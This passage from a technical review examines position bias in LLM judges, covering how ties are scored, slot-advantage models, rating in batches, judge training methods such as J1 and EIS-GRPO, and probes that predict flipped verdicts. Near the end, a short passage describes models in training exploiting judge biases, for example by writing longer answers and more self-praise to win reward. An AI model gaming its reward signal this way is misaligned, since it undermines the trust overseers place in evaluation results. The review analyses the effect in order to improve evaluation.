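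The paper then combined the five judges by majority vote. Here are the results for three of the selection methods on 156 questions. The half-win scores are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Selection method | Wins / losses / ties | Ties dropped | Ties count as half a win | Wins as share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPP | 54 / 7 / 95 | 89% | 65% | 35% |
| W₁ Minimizer | 51 / 8 / 97 | 86% | 64% | 33% |
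| WassRank OT | 66 / 28 / 62 | 70% | 62% | 42% |

WassRank OT has the most wins but also by far the most losses. It ranks first if the score is the share of all questions won, and last under the other two rules. None of these scores is wrong, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how many comparisons had no winner.

Graded verdicts can be scored in more ways. Suppose a judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers X in the other. Yorke counts this as a win for X, because the average of the two verdicts is above zero. If a slight preference counts as a full win and a tie as half a win, X gets 0.75. *Before the Action* (2026) gives a slight preference 0.75 and a tie 0.5, for an average of 0.625. An evaluator who treats any disagreement between the orders as a tie would give X 0.5. In Yorke's data, counting such cases as ties reduced the share of prompts whose result changed on a rerun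 only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Removing the tie option doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues show that one cannot tell from forced choices how often a judge considered two answers equal, because the same percentages could come from real preferences or from ties the judge had to break.

A judge prompt that produces more stable verdicts may also produce more ties. When Yorke's judge returned only a label, without reasoning first, the share of prompts whose verdict changed on a rerun fell from 21.2% to 5.6%. But ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by about four points.

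### Some candidates may gain more from a slot

So far, *b* has been the same whichever candidate comes first. Now let *b*ₓ be the advantage X gets from coming first and *b*ᵧ the advantage Y gets. The log-odds that the judge picks X are:

with X first: *d* + *b*ₓ

with Y first: *d* − *b*ᵧ

average: *d* + (*b*ₓ − *b*ᵧ) ÷ 2

Half the difference between the two advantages therefore remains in the average. Suppose the judge has no preference between the contents (*d* = 0), but coming first gives X an advantage of 1.4 and Y an advantage of only 0.6. X then wins 80.2% of the time when it is first and 35.4% when it is second. A judge with *d* = 0.4 and a constant *b* of 1 would produce the same win rates. Repeating the two orders can't distinguish these judges, because two win rates aren't enough to determine three unknown quantities.

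The same issue arises in sport, where some teams may gain more than others from playing at home. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a model that gives each team one strength at home and another away. If three or more systems are compared with each other in both orders, such a model can estimate how much each gains from the first slot. But it can't show whether the first slot makes a system look better than it is or the second makes it look worse, so any single figure for the system's real strength depends on which of these is assumed.

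A slot advantage can vary from pair to pair without biasing the average over both orders, as long as both candidates in a pair gain equally from holding the slot. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, proposes a chess model in which the advantage of moving first depends on the average strength of the two players. Swapping colours doesn't change the players' average strength, so the advantage still cancels when the log-odds are averaged.

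*The Format is the Filter* (2026) shows how the bias can vary between pairs. It separated slot bias from preference by judging 500 candidates in both orders, then checked the result on pairs of identical answers. A Nemotron judge favoured the first slot by 0.89 on the study's scale when the answers differed and by 0.92 when they were identical. DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the second slot by 0.33 on different answers but, like the judges in other duplicate tests, called a tie on nearly all identical pairs (over 95%). A single constant therefore can't describe their bias on both kinds of pair.

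There is little direct evidence on how often answer order benefits one candidate more than the other. Some judges were less confident when the sound research proposal came second, which suggests that order may affect good and flawed answers differently. If the difference varies at random between questions, it should largely cancel over a large benchmark. It is more worrying when one system's answers share a feature, such as an unusual format, that helps them more in one slot. Human labels or separate scores for each answer could serve as a check, but they have their own biases.

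### Verdicts may go missing in one order

Suppose an evaluator gives Judge P 50 questions with X first and 50 with X second, and one in five calls fails when X is first. If the failures are random, 40 verdicts remain with X first and 50 with X second. X's win rate is 75% when it is first and 45% when it is second, so its overall win rate is 58.3% instead of the 60% it would be if no calls failed.

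*LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, retries an invalid call once and, if the retry also fails, records a tie to avoid systematic bias. In this example, recording the ten failed calls as ties would lower X's win rate further, to 57.5%, because the ties, though individually neutral, replace verdicts that X would usually have won.

Yorke judged every pair in both orders and kept only prompts with a usable verdict in both. This keeps the two orders balanced, and it lost little data because 16,996 of 17,000 calls returned a verdict. Dropping prompts works less well when failures are common and depend on the content. For example, some judges write longer reasoning when the better answer comes second, so a limit on output length could cut off more verdicts in that order. The remaining pairs would then not represent the full set.

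*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how judges respond to reworded prompts, records refusals separately from replies that the program can't interpret. If the evaluator drops refusals, each judge's score covers only the items it answered, so two judges may be scored on different items. The study therefore also compares judges on the items they all answered, and reports a stricter score that counts every refusal as an inconsistency.

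An evaluator can calculate the most that missing verdicts could change a win rate. If 5 of 100 questions have no usable verdict, counting them all as wins for X and then all as losses gives two scores 5 percentage points apart. If X leads in both cases, the missing verdicts can't have decided the result.

### When a judge rates many items in one prompt

Evaluators sometimes put a list of items in one prompt and ask the judge to rate each one. This avoids repeating the instructions and lets the judge apply the same standard to all of them, but each rating may depend on the ones before it. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) examines whether shuffling the list and averaging the ratings removes this effect.

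Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each rated the same 30 research proposals 200 times, for a total of 6,000 ratings per judge. Every batch contained all 30 proposals in a new random order, and the judge accepted or rejected each in turn. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Because the order was random, differences between the proposals are unlikely to explain the gap.

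Li and Ding describe the ratings with this model:

log-odds of acceptance = θ + β × previous + γ × first + *u*

θ is the quality of the item in the judge's view. "Previous" is 1 if the judge accepted the preceding item and 0 otherwise, and "first" is 1 only for the first item in the batch. The last term, *u*, makes the judge more or less lenient across a whole batch. A negative β, as found for all three judges, means that accepting one item makes the judge less likely to accept the next. One previous rating was enough to describe Gemini, while the other two judges needed three previous ratings.

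Being first in a batch can greatly raise an item's chance of acceptance. With an estimated β of −1.06 and γ of 1.88, Claude would accept the first of six equally good items 91% of the time, the second 42% of the time and each of the rest between 51% and 54% of the time. For Gemini the two effects nearly cancel, and the rates would stay between 66% and 70%.

To test the model, Li and Ding collected 100 new batches from each judge and compared them with the model's predictions from the earlier data. They measured how often an acceptance or rejection came one, two or three places after another. Of the 36 frequencies, 34 fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals, about as many as expected from an accurate model. The narrow intervals make this a meaningful test, but it covers only one task and three small commercial models.

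#### Picking the best item

Shuffling and averaging work fairly well for finding the best item. Over many batches, every item appears in nearly the same mix of situations, and in any given situation a better item is more likely to be accepted. Li and Ding prove that the best item will eventually have the highest average if its lead is large enough. They need this condition because an item can never follow itself, so the mix of preceding items differs slightly between items.

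A Williams square can make the averages more precise when there are few batches. It is a set of orders in which each item appears once in every position and once immediately after every other item. This is one for four items:

| Batch | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

For example, B follows A in batch 1, D in batch 3 and C in batch 4. Rotating the list would also put each item in every position, but B would then follow A in every batch except the one where B came first.

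Li and Ding simulated six items, one slightly better than the rest. With a judge like Claude, a Williams square raised the chance of picking the best item from 46.7% to 47.9% with 6 batches and from 48.1% to 51.2% with 18. With a judge like Gemini, it made no detectable difference, because position had little effect on that judge. The advantage also shrinks with longer lists, because the unusual first position is a smaller part of each batch.

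#### Comparing groups of items

The same averages can mislead when they are used to compare the quality of two groups of items, such as the answers produced by two systems. Li and Ding define a group's quality as the average of its θ values, but the usual method averages acceptance rates. Acceptance rate is a nonlinear function of θ, so the spread of a group's θ values affects its average acceptance rate.

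Take two groups of two items and ignore the effects of order. Both items in group A have θ = 1, so the judge accepts each 73.1% of the time. In group B, one item has θ = −1 and the other θ = 3, with acceptance rates of 26.9% and 95.3%. The average θ is 1 in both groups, but the average acceptance rate is 73.1% for A and 61.1% for B. For groups with the same average θ and similarly shaped distributions, the error is approximately:

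½ × curvature × (variance of θ in A − variance of θ in B)

The curvature describes how the acceptance rate bends as a function of θ, measured at the groups' shared average. It is negative where the judge accepts most items, which lowers the more varied group's acceptance rate, and positive where the judge rejects most items, which raises it. Pairwise margins shrink for the same mathematical reason, which is that probabilities are averaged instead of log-odds.

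More data doesn't help, because it shrinks the random noise but not the error. Suppose the error is a false difference of 2 percentage points, and the standard error with 25 batches is 4 points. The false difference is then half a standard error and looks like noise. With 400 batches, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the same false difference passes the usual test for statistical significance.

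This happens in Li and Ding's main simulation, which compares two groups of 15 items with equal average quality, one much more varied than the other. An unbiased method should name each group the winner about half the time, and a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of runs.

| Batches | Simple averages name the varied group as better | Simple averages find a significant difference |
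| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 83.1% | 18.1% |
| 150 | 98.1% | 54.9% |

Using Williams squares instead of random orders didn't change the problem. The varied group was still named as better 98.5% of the time at 150 batches. Balancing the order makes the averages less noisy, but it doesn't change what they measure. When the groups had equal spread and a real difference in quality, comparing simple averages identified the better group in at least 99.8% of runs.

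#### Estimating quality from the model

Li and Ding propose fitting their model to the ratings from randomly ordered batches and comparing the groups' average θ. The model estimates each item's quality together with the effects of earlier ratings, first position and batch leniency. In the simulation with equal groups, a standard test based on the model gave false positives in 3.8% to 5.5% of runs. A second test, which repeatedly resamples whole batches, gave false positives in 18.2% of runs with 30 batches and 6.0% to 8.2% with more.

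The method also worked with a simplified model, given enough batches. When each of the simulated judge's ratings depended on the previous three but the fitted model included only one, false positives fell from 24.5% with 30 batches to 5.5% with 150. With simple averages, they rose from 26.0% to 70.5%.

Li and Ding then compared two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. Each method had found 15 pairs of terms that the other had missed. The same three judges rated all 30 pairs as meaningful or not, in 160 random orders. An earlier human assessment had favoured one of the methods, GNC-lasso, so a positive difference in the table matches the human result.

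| Judge | Difference in average ratings | Result from averages | Difference in θ | Result from the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +9.2 points | agrees | +2.30 | agrees |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.7 points | inconclusive | +1.16 | agrees |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.8 points | disagrees | −0.18 | inconclusive |

The model did better in this example, but the evidence is limited. The human assessment comes from the 2020 paper, co-written by Li, that introduced GNC-lasso, so it isn't independent. Many pairs also received the same rating in every batch, including 60% of those rated by Gemini. The data alone can't give these pairs a finite θ, because a higher value always fits a perfect acceptance record better. Li and Ding therefore add an assumption that favours moderate values, which could influence the result when so many ratings are unanimous.

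The right method also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wants to know what share of each system's answers the judge would accept needs the average acceptance rate, which may really be lower for a more varied system. A difference in that rate between systems is misleading if the evaluator reads it as a difference in average θ. The rate also applies only to batches like those in the test, because earlier ratings affect later ones.

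Li and Ding's theory covers only yes-or-no ratings and requires every item to fit in one prompt. Evaluators could give each item its own prompt to keep earlier ratings from influencing later ones, but the judge would then lose the shared standard, and differences in spread would still affect the average acceptance rate.

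## Does random placement in training produce a judge that ignores order?

Random placement does not produce a judge that ignores order. When the better answer comes first in half of the training pairs, favouring one position doesn't help the judge pick the better answer, and its average preference for one position often shrinks. But its verdicts on individual pairs can still change when the answers are swapped. In the two studies that compare training methods most directly, 24% to 37% of verdicts depended on order after training on balanced data. Methods that link the two orders of each pair during training lowered this to between 19% and 29%.

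### How a judge learns to favour a slot

Developers can turn a general language model into a specialised judge by training it on pairs for which they know the better answer. Suppose the better answer comes first in a share *q* of these pairs, and the judge can't tell the answers apart. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the correct verdict. If the judge picks the first slot with probability *r*, its average loss is:

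loss = −*q* ln *r* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *r*)

This is smallest when *r* = *q*. With *q* = 0.8, the judge does best by picking the first slot 80% of the time, which in log-odds is a slot preference of:

*b* = ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The same preference helps when the judge has some evidence about the answers. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that the better answer is first equal the evidence from the content plus ln(*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)). The imbalance therefore adds a constant to every comparison, as *b* does in the two-number model. If the judge later favours X's content by *d* = 0.4, it will pick X 86% of the time when X is first and 27% when X is second.

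With *q* = 0.5 the constant is ln 1 = 0, so balanced data remove the incentive. But equal numbers of "first" and "second" labels may not be enough. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of maths and chat pairs, and the better answer comes first in 80% of the maths pairs and 20% of the chat pairs. Although the labels balance overall, a judge that recognises the topic can still reduce its loss by favouring the first slot on maths and the second on chat. Random placement avoids this in a large dataset because it balances the labels within each topic.

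### Why balance doesn't make the verdicts agree

Balanced training removes a judge's net preference for a slot, but it doesn't make the judge consistent. When the judge can't tell two answers apart, its best policy under this training is to pick either slot at random with equal probability. It then chooses the same answer in both orders only half the time.

Training on both orders of every pair doesn't guarantee a judge that ignores order. Suppose X is the better answer, and the judge picks it with probability *p*₁ when it is first and *p*₂ when it is second. The average loss over the two copies is −½ ln(*p*₁ × *p*₂), which depends only on the product of the two probabilities. A judge with probabilities of 90% and 40% therefore has the same loss as a consistent judge with 60% in both orders, because 0.9 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6 are both 0.36.

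An additional penalty can break this tie. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and used this loss:

loss = cross-entropy + ζ × average of (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The second term is zero only if the judge gives X the same chance in both slots. The researchers set ζ to 0.1, so the penalty adds 0.025 to the inconsistent judge's cross-entropy of 0.511 and nothing to the consistent judge's. They kept ζ small to preserve some difference between the slots.

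After training on about 262,000 human-labelled comparisons, the judge was almost equally accurate in both orders on data like its training data (68.3% and 68.4%). On unfamiliar data, its accuracy differed by about four points between the orders (74.4% and 70.5%). The judge's probabilities must still have depended on order even on the familiar data, because averaging them across the two orders raised accuracy to 69.5%, and averaging would have changed nothing if *p*₁ and *p*₂ had been equal on every pair. The paper doesn't include a run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

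### Early training recipes

Developers of fine-tuned judges have mostly relied on either random placement or swapped copies. The 2023 judge family JudgeLM used an early form of swapped copies called swap augmentation. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used random placement. They asked a language model to answer a user's request and then to answer a slightly different request. They treated the second answer as the worse one, so they needed no human labels. They placed the two answers in random order, let the judge assess each pair up to 15 times, and trained it on one of its correct judgments.

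Keeping only correct judgments can undo random placement. Judge P from the worked example is right 75% of the time when X, the better answer, comes first and 45% when it comes second. If P judges each pair once and the developer discards its mistakes, X will be first in 62.5% of the remaining examples. The next round of training would then reward a preference for the first slot. Letting the judge try each pair several times reduces the problem, because it usually gets at least one attempt right. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also drew equal numbers of examples with each label after filtering.

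They trained Llama 3 70B in five rounds and tested it on comparisons derived from human ratings. The average accuracy over both orders rose from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the final judge was nearly as accurate in one order (71.6%) as in the other (70.3%). Its consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it got right in both orders, rose less, from 56.5% to 60.6%. Each flip is right in exactly one order, so the flip rate follows from these figures:

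flip rate = 2 × (average accuracy − consistent accuracy)

This gives about 18% before training and 21% after. The judge became more accurate and had almost no net preference for either slot, but its verdicts changed with the order at least as often as before.

Perfectly balanced training examples don't even guarantee that a judge's net preference for one position will be small. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a judge of creative writing from Qwen3-32B. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, and it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. To keep this preference out of the training data, they used only the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders. They included both orders of each pair, so the better text came first in exactly half of the 1,000 training examples. The fine-tuned judge still clearly favoured the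 second text. The paper doesn't explain why, but one pass over 1,000 examples may have been too little to override a preference the base model already had.

### Reinforcement learning for judges

In supervised training, a judge learns to reproduce judgments that someone has already written. Reinforcement learning lets the judge write its own reasoning and verdict, then gives it a reward if the verdict is correct. Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge answers the same prompt many times, and each reply receives an "advantage":

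advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to unbalanced data than supervised training is. If the better answer comes first in a fraction *q* of pairs, a judge that can't tell the answers apart and picks the first slot with probability *r* earns an average reward of *r* × *q* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *q*). When *q* is even slightly above one half, this reward is highest at *r* = 1. At *q* = 55%, supervised training would teach the judge to pick the first slot 55% of the time, whereas reinforcement learning would push it towards always picking it.

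With exactly balanced data, the average reward on such pairs is one half whatever the judge does, so the reward neither creates a slot preference nor removes an existing one. Also, if a judge always picks the first slot, all its replies to a given prompt earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

If the judge is rewarded only when its verdict is correct in both orders, always picking the first slot no longer earns anything on a pair it can't tell apart. Flipping a coin for each order earns a quarter of the reward on average, and choosing the same answer both times earns half. The judge therefore gets more reward by basing its verdict on something in the text, though this could be an irrelevant feature such as length.

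### A reward for being right in both orders

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this reward on Llama 3.1 8B. Their training set contained 22,000 pairs of answers, 17,000 to chatbot requests and 5,000 to maths problems. They compared three versions of the training: one showed each pair in a single random order, one put both orders in the same batch and rewarded each correct verdict separately, and one gave a reward only when both verdicts were correct. They also trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs, rewarding it for giving the better answer the higher score.

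The tests were PPE Correctness, with about 12,700 pairs, and JudgeBench, with 350 difficult pairs. For pointwise judges, the table shows how often the two answers received equal scores instead of how often the verdict flipped.

| Judge | PPE: flips or ties | PPE: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: flips or ties | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, before training | 44.1% | 30.2% | 37.4% | 32.3% |
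| 8B, one random order | 36.7% | 38.3% | 32.9% | 36.6% |
| 8B, both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 27.7% | 42.0% |
| 8B, reward only if right in both | 28.7% | 43.9% | 26.0% | 45.4% |
| 70B, both orders | 21.9% | 61.2% | 20.6% | 60.0% |
| 8B pointwise, before training | 25.1% | 42.9% | 26.9% | 46.3% |
| 8B pointwise, trained | 9.4% | 53.8% | 8.0% | 57.7% |
| 70B pointwise, trained | 13.7% | 65.0% | 16.6% | 60.0% |

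On PPE, showing the judge both orders was no better than choosing one at random. The flip rate fell only when the reward required both verdicts to be correct. Both-order data seemed to help on JudgeBench, but the 5.2-point difference amounts to only 18 pairs, so the PPE result deserves more weight.

The trained judges probably kept a sizeable slot preference on JudgeBench as well. The untrained judge's accuracy differed by 25 points between the benchmark's two orders. After training with one random order, the gap was 11 points in the opposite direction. It was 12 points in the original direction after training with both orders, and 12 points in the opposite direction with the stricter reward. Training roughly halved the gap, but which order the judge did better in seems to have been largely accidental. Although the training data had no such imbalance, the judges were not neutral on a different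 set of questions.

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent without making it more accurate on average. On PPE, the average accuracy over both orders was 58.8% with both-order data and 58.3% with the stricter reward. Some verdicts that had changed with the order became correct in both orders, and slightly more became wrong in both. This would happen if the reward teaches the judge to pick the same answer in both orders, whether or not it can tell which is better.

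Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that pointwise judging outperforms pairwise judging on consistent accuracy, which counts both flips and ties between two scores as errors. The pointwise judge had far fewer ties than the pairwise judge had flips. If each tie or flip counts as half correct, the advantage disappears on PPE, where the trained 8B judges score 58.5% pointwise and 58.8% pairwise with both-order data. On JudgeBench the pointwise judge remains ahead at 8B (61.7% against 57.3%), but at 70B the pairwise judge leads on both benchmarks. A pointwise judge is a good choice when stable verdicts matter most, although other order effects can still influence its scores.

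A judge can also have a low flip rate without being accurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method, changed only 25.7% of its verdicts on PPE, fewer than any of the pairwise 8B judges in the table. But it was right in both orders on only 37.3% of pairs, because it was wrong in both more often than they were.

### Comparing the two orders during the update

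Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, left the requirement for each verdict unchanged and altered how GRPO calculates the advantage. Their method, called EIS-GRPO, treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent versions of one problem. It works as follows for each training pair:

1. The program creates two prompts, one for each order, and changes the correct label to match.
2. The judge writes 16 replies to each prompt, where ordinary GRPO would have it write 32 replies to one prompt.
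3. Each reply earns 1 point for a correct verdict, plus or minus half a point for its format.
4. The program calculates one advantage relative to the 16 replies in the same order and another relative to all 32, and adds them together.
5. The update changes the probability of each reply in the order that produced it.

Suppose the judge is right on 12 of 16 replies when the better answer comes first and on 4 of 16 when it comes second. If all the replies have the correct format, their advantages are:

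| Reply | Relative to the same order | Relative to both orders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better answer first, right | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| Better answer first, wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Better answer second, right | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Better answer second, wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

Comparing replies across both orders matters most when the judge always picks the first slot. All 16 replies are then right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO compares replies only within each order, so every reply gets an advantage of zero and the judge learns nothing. Comparing all 32 replies together gives the correct ones +1 and the wrong ones −1, so the judge can learn from the pair.

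The researchers trained an existing 7B judge, CompassJudger, on about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to maths and reading problems. In the next table, "balanced" data contain each pair once, with the correct answer first in half the pairs, and "duplicated" data contain each pair in both orders, as separate examples. The second benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, has 1,483 pairs. The accuracy columns give consistent accuracy.

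| Training | JudgeBench: consistency | JudgeBench: accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench: consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.9% | 49.1% | 68.6% | 37.7% |
| Supervised, balanced | 62.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 33.0% |
| GRPO, balanced | 73.4% | 52.0% | 75.5% | 41.3% |
| GRPO, duplicated, same training time | 76.0% | 51.1% | 71.6% | 38.8% |
| GRPO, duplicated, twice the time | 77.7% | 51.7% | 78.0% | 42.0% |
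| Joint comparison only | 69.4% | 49.1% | 68.6% | 38.0% |
| EIS-GRPO | 81.1% | 56.9% | 80.5% | 45.0% |

Supervised training made the judge less consistent, even though its examples had balanced labels. The judge was trained to imitate reasoning written by Llama 3.1 70B, the teacher model. Xu, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of this reasoning and the teacher's limits caused the decline.

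The fairest comparison for EIS-GRPO is training on duplicated data for the same amount of time. Both methods use 16 replies per order and the same number of updates, so the main difference is the joint comparison. Consistency was higher with EIS-GRPO, by about 5 points on JudgeBench and 9 points on ReasoningJudgeBench. But using the joint comparison alone left the judge almost unchanged. The researchers explain that correct replies in the harder order then get too little credit. In the example above, such a reply has an advantage of 1.00 instead of 2.73.

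The gain also depended on the number of replies. With 24 replies per pair instead of 32, EIS-GRPO reached a consistency of 72.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench, which is below ordinary GRPO on balanced data. It reached 74.9% with 16 replies and 80.0% with 64. The jump between 24 and 32 is surprisingly abrupt, but some of it may be chance variation between training runs, since the paper gives one result for each setting.

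As in *J1*, most of the improvement came from making unstable verdicts stable. If every inconsistent pair was right in exactly one order, CompassJudger's average accuracy across the two orders rose from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. An evaluator who already averages both orders would therefore gain little accuracy from this training. It would be more useful to someone who makes a single call per pair and needs a verdict that doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

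Xu, Zhou and colleagues describe inconsistent verdicts as a sign of random guessing. They may be right about some reasoning problems, but judges in *Tampered ML* often identified the real flaw in one order and still changed their verdict when the answers were swapped.

### Balance within each batch

Reinforcement learning corrected the preference for the second text that Jia and colleagues had found in their writing judge. The share of first-slot picks gradually approached 50% but still varied from one training batch to the next. To reduce this variation, the researchers adjusted the weight of correct verdicts according to how often the judge had picked each slot in the current batch.

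Suppose a batch contains 100 verdicts and 60 favour the first text. The method multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict by 40/50, or 0.8, if the judge picked the first text, and by 60/50, or 1.2, if it picked the second. The judge therefore learns more from correct verdicts for the slot it picks less often. The variation between batches visibly declined with this weighting.

But a steady share of 50% shows only that the flips towards the two slots cancel out, as they do for Judge Q. The paper doesn't report how often the writing judge chose the same text in both orders, so it's unclear whether the judge's individual verdicts became more stable.

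Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) found a much larger imbalance during reinforcement learning. In *MJ1*, they trained a model with 3 billion active parameters to compare answers that can include images. The correct labels were balanced, but the judge picked "A" about twice as often as "B" within each batch, a net preference of roughly 33 percentage points. Adding a reward for consistency made the judge pick the two nearly equally often.

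The consistency check repeats only the last part of the judgment. The judge first describes the images, lists the claims in each answer and compares the claims with the images. The program then swaps the two answers and the references to them in these notes, deletes the final evaluation and scores, and has the judge write those parts again. The judge earns the reward if it still prefers the same answer after the swap. Reusing the notes saves computation, but the check can miss an order effect that arises while the judge is writing them.

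The reward also differs from the one in *J1* because the judge can earn points for a wrong verdict. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a consistent one earns another, and the format earns up to 0.2. A judge that is wrong in both orders can therefore earn as much as one that is right at first and changes its verdict after the swap. The method limits this problem by skipping questions on which every original verdict was wrong. The final judge achieved 77.0% accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Kumar and colleagues don't report the judge's flip rate on that benchmark, or how much of its accuracy came from the consistency reward.

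### When an order-sensitive judge supplies the rewards

Trained judges are often used to reward answers while another model is in training. Some are too sensitive to order to do this with a single call. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested RRM-7B on pairs in which one answer follows a detailed instruction better than the other. It was right 75.8% of the time in one order and 29.6% in the other, so its verdict must have changed with the order on at least 46% of pairs. With the orders mixed, its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

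Even with random placement, a judge's strong preference for one slot shrinks the reward differences that the model in training learns from, just as it shrinks margins in an evaluation. With *d* = 0.4 and *b* = 2, an advantage of about 10 points in win rate falls to about 4.

Random placement also adds noise. Suppose the judge compares two new answers from that model with the same reference answer, and the program chooses the order separately for each comparison. Half the time, one new answer comes before the reference and the other comes after it. At *b* = 2, the one before the reference then beats it about nine times in ten, and the other does so fewer than two times in ten. Training would usually reward the one placed before the reference, even if it is the worse of the two.

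Putting all the new answers to a question in the same slot avoids this noise under GRPO. Each answer gets roughly the same benefit from its slot, and most of that benefit disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A fixed order is therefore less harmful here than in a comparison of two systems, where it shifts the win rate directly. But the useful differences in reward between the answers still shrink, and subtracting the average doesn't cancel the bias if some answers benefit more from the slot than others.

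Xu, Liu and colleagues instead call the judge in both orders and average the results:

reward = ½ × (1 if the new answer wins when first) + ½ × (1 if it wins when second)

An answer that wins in only one order earns half a point. When the training uses chosen and rejected answers instead, it includes only the pairs for which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This removes unreliable labels, but also many of the closest comparisons. Xu, Zuo and colleagues average the judge's probabilities from the two orders, so an answer identical to the reference earns exactly 0.5.

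Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a judge, Rubric-ARM, that first writes a list of criteria and then compares the answers against it. They shuffled the order of the answers during training, and the judge's accuracy in the two orders differed by only 1.3 points on average across six benchmarks, compared with 22 points for RRM-7B. The researchers credit the shuffling, but they don't test the same judge without it. The accuracy of an earlier judge of similar design, which used only supervised training, differed by 2.5 points, so the written criteria may account for much of the stability. Nearly equal accuracies also don't show how many individual verdicts flip when the order changes.

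Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.8 points on a set of instruction and preference tests before training. Its average rose to 55.4 after training with rewards from Rubric-ARM, and to 52.3 with rewards from another judge, RM-R1. RM-R1 is more sensitive to order, with average accuracy differences of 4.6 and 6.2 points for its two 7B versions. But the two judges also differ in accuracy and in their use of written criteria, so order sensitivity may explain little or none of the gap in test scores.

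A model in training can exploit some of a judge's biases. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained models on four preference datasets and measured the models' quality with a separate preference model. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, because they had begun to fit errors in the training signal. A preference for long answers is an easy error to fit. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, a model trained with a conventional reward model wrote answers about 45% longer than one trained with the pairwise judge, and seven times as much text explaining why its own answer was good.

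Position bias is harder to exploit because the model being trained can't choose the slot its answer goes in. The bias mainly makes the rewards weaker and noisier. But if a feature of the answers helps more in one slot than in the other, training could make that feature more common, and averaging both orders would not fully remove the incentive to use it.

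## Can order effects be reduced without judging every pair twice?

Evaluators can reduce order effects with little more than one call per pair, but the methods that do this require other resources, such as access to the judge's internal activity or thousands of human labels. With most of these methods, some verdicts would still change if the answers were swapped. Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but the order of the options in the scoring rubric then affects the scores.

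### Predicting which verdicts will flip

When an LLM judges a pair of answers in both orders, the second call usually returns the same winner as the first. An evaluator who knew in advance which verdicts would flip could repeat only those comparisons. *Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether a judge's internal activity during the first call predicts a flip.

The judge reads a pair in one order, writes brief reasoning and a confidence score, and gives its verdict as a single token. Just before the verdict, the researchers record the activity in one layer of the network. They use a probe, a simple logistic regression, to estimate from this activity the probability that the judge would choose the other answer if the order were swapped. Training the probe requires pairs judged in both orders, but no human labels.

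The study used 534 pairs from JudgeBench and four small open judges. In the table, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that flips than to one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline predicts flips from the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the two verdict labels, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice. For the last column, the researchers applied the JudgeBench probes unchanged to 1,802 MT-bench comparisons.

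| Judge | JudgeBench verdicts that flipped | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, probe | AUROC, probe on MT-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

Random variation doesn't explain these flips. When the researchers repeated 100 pairs in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

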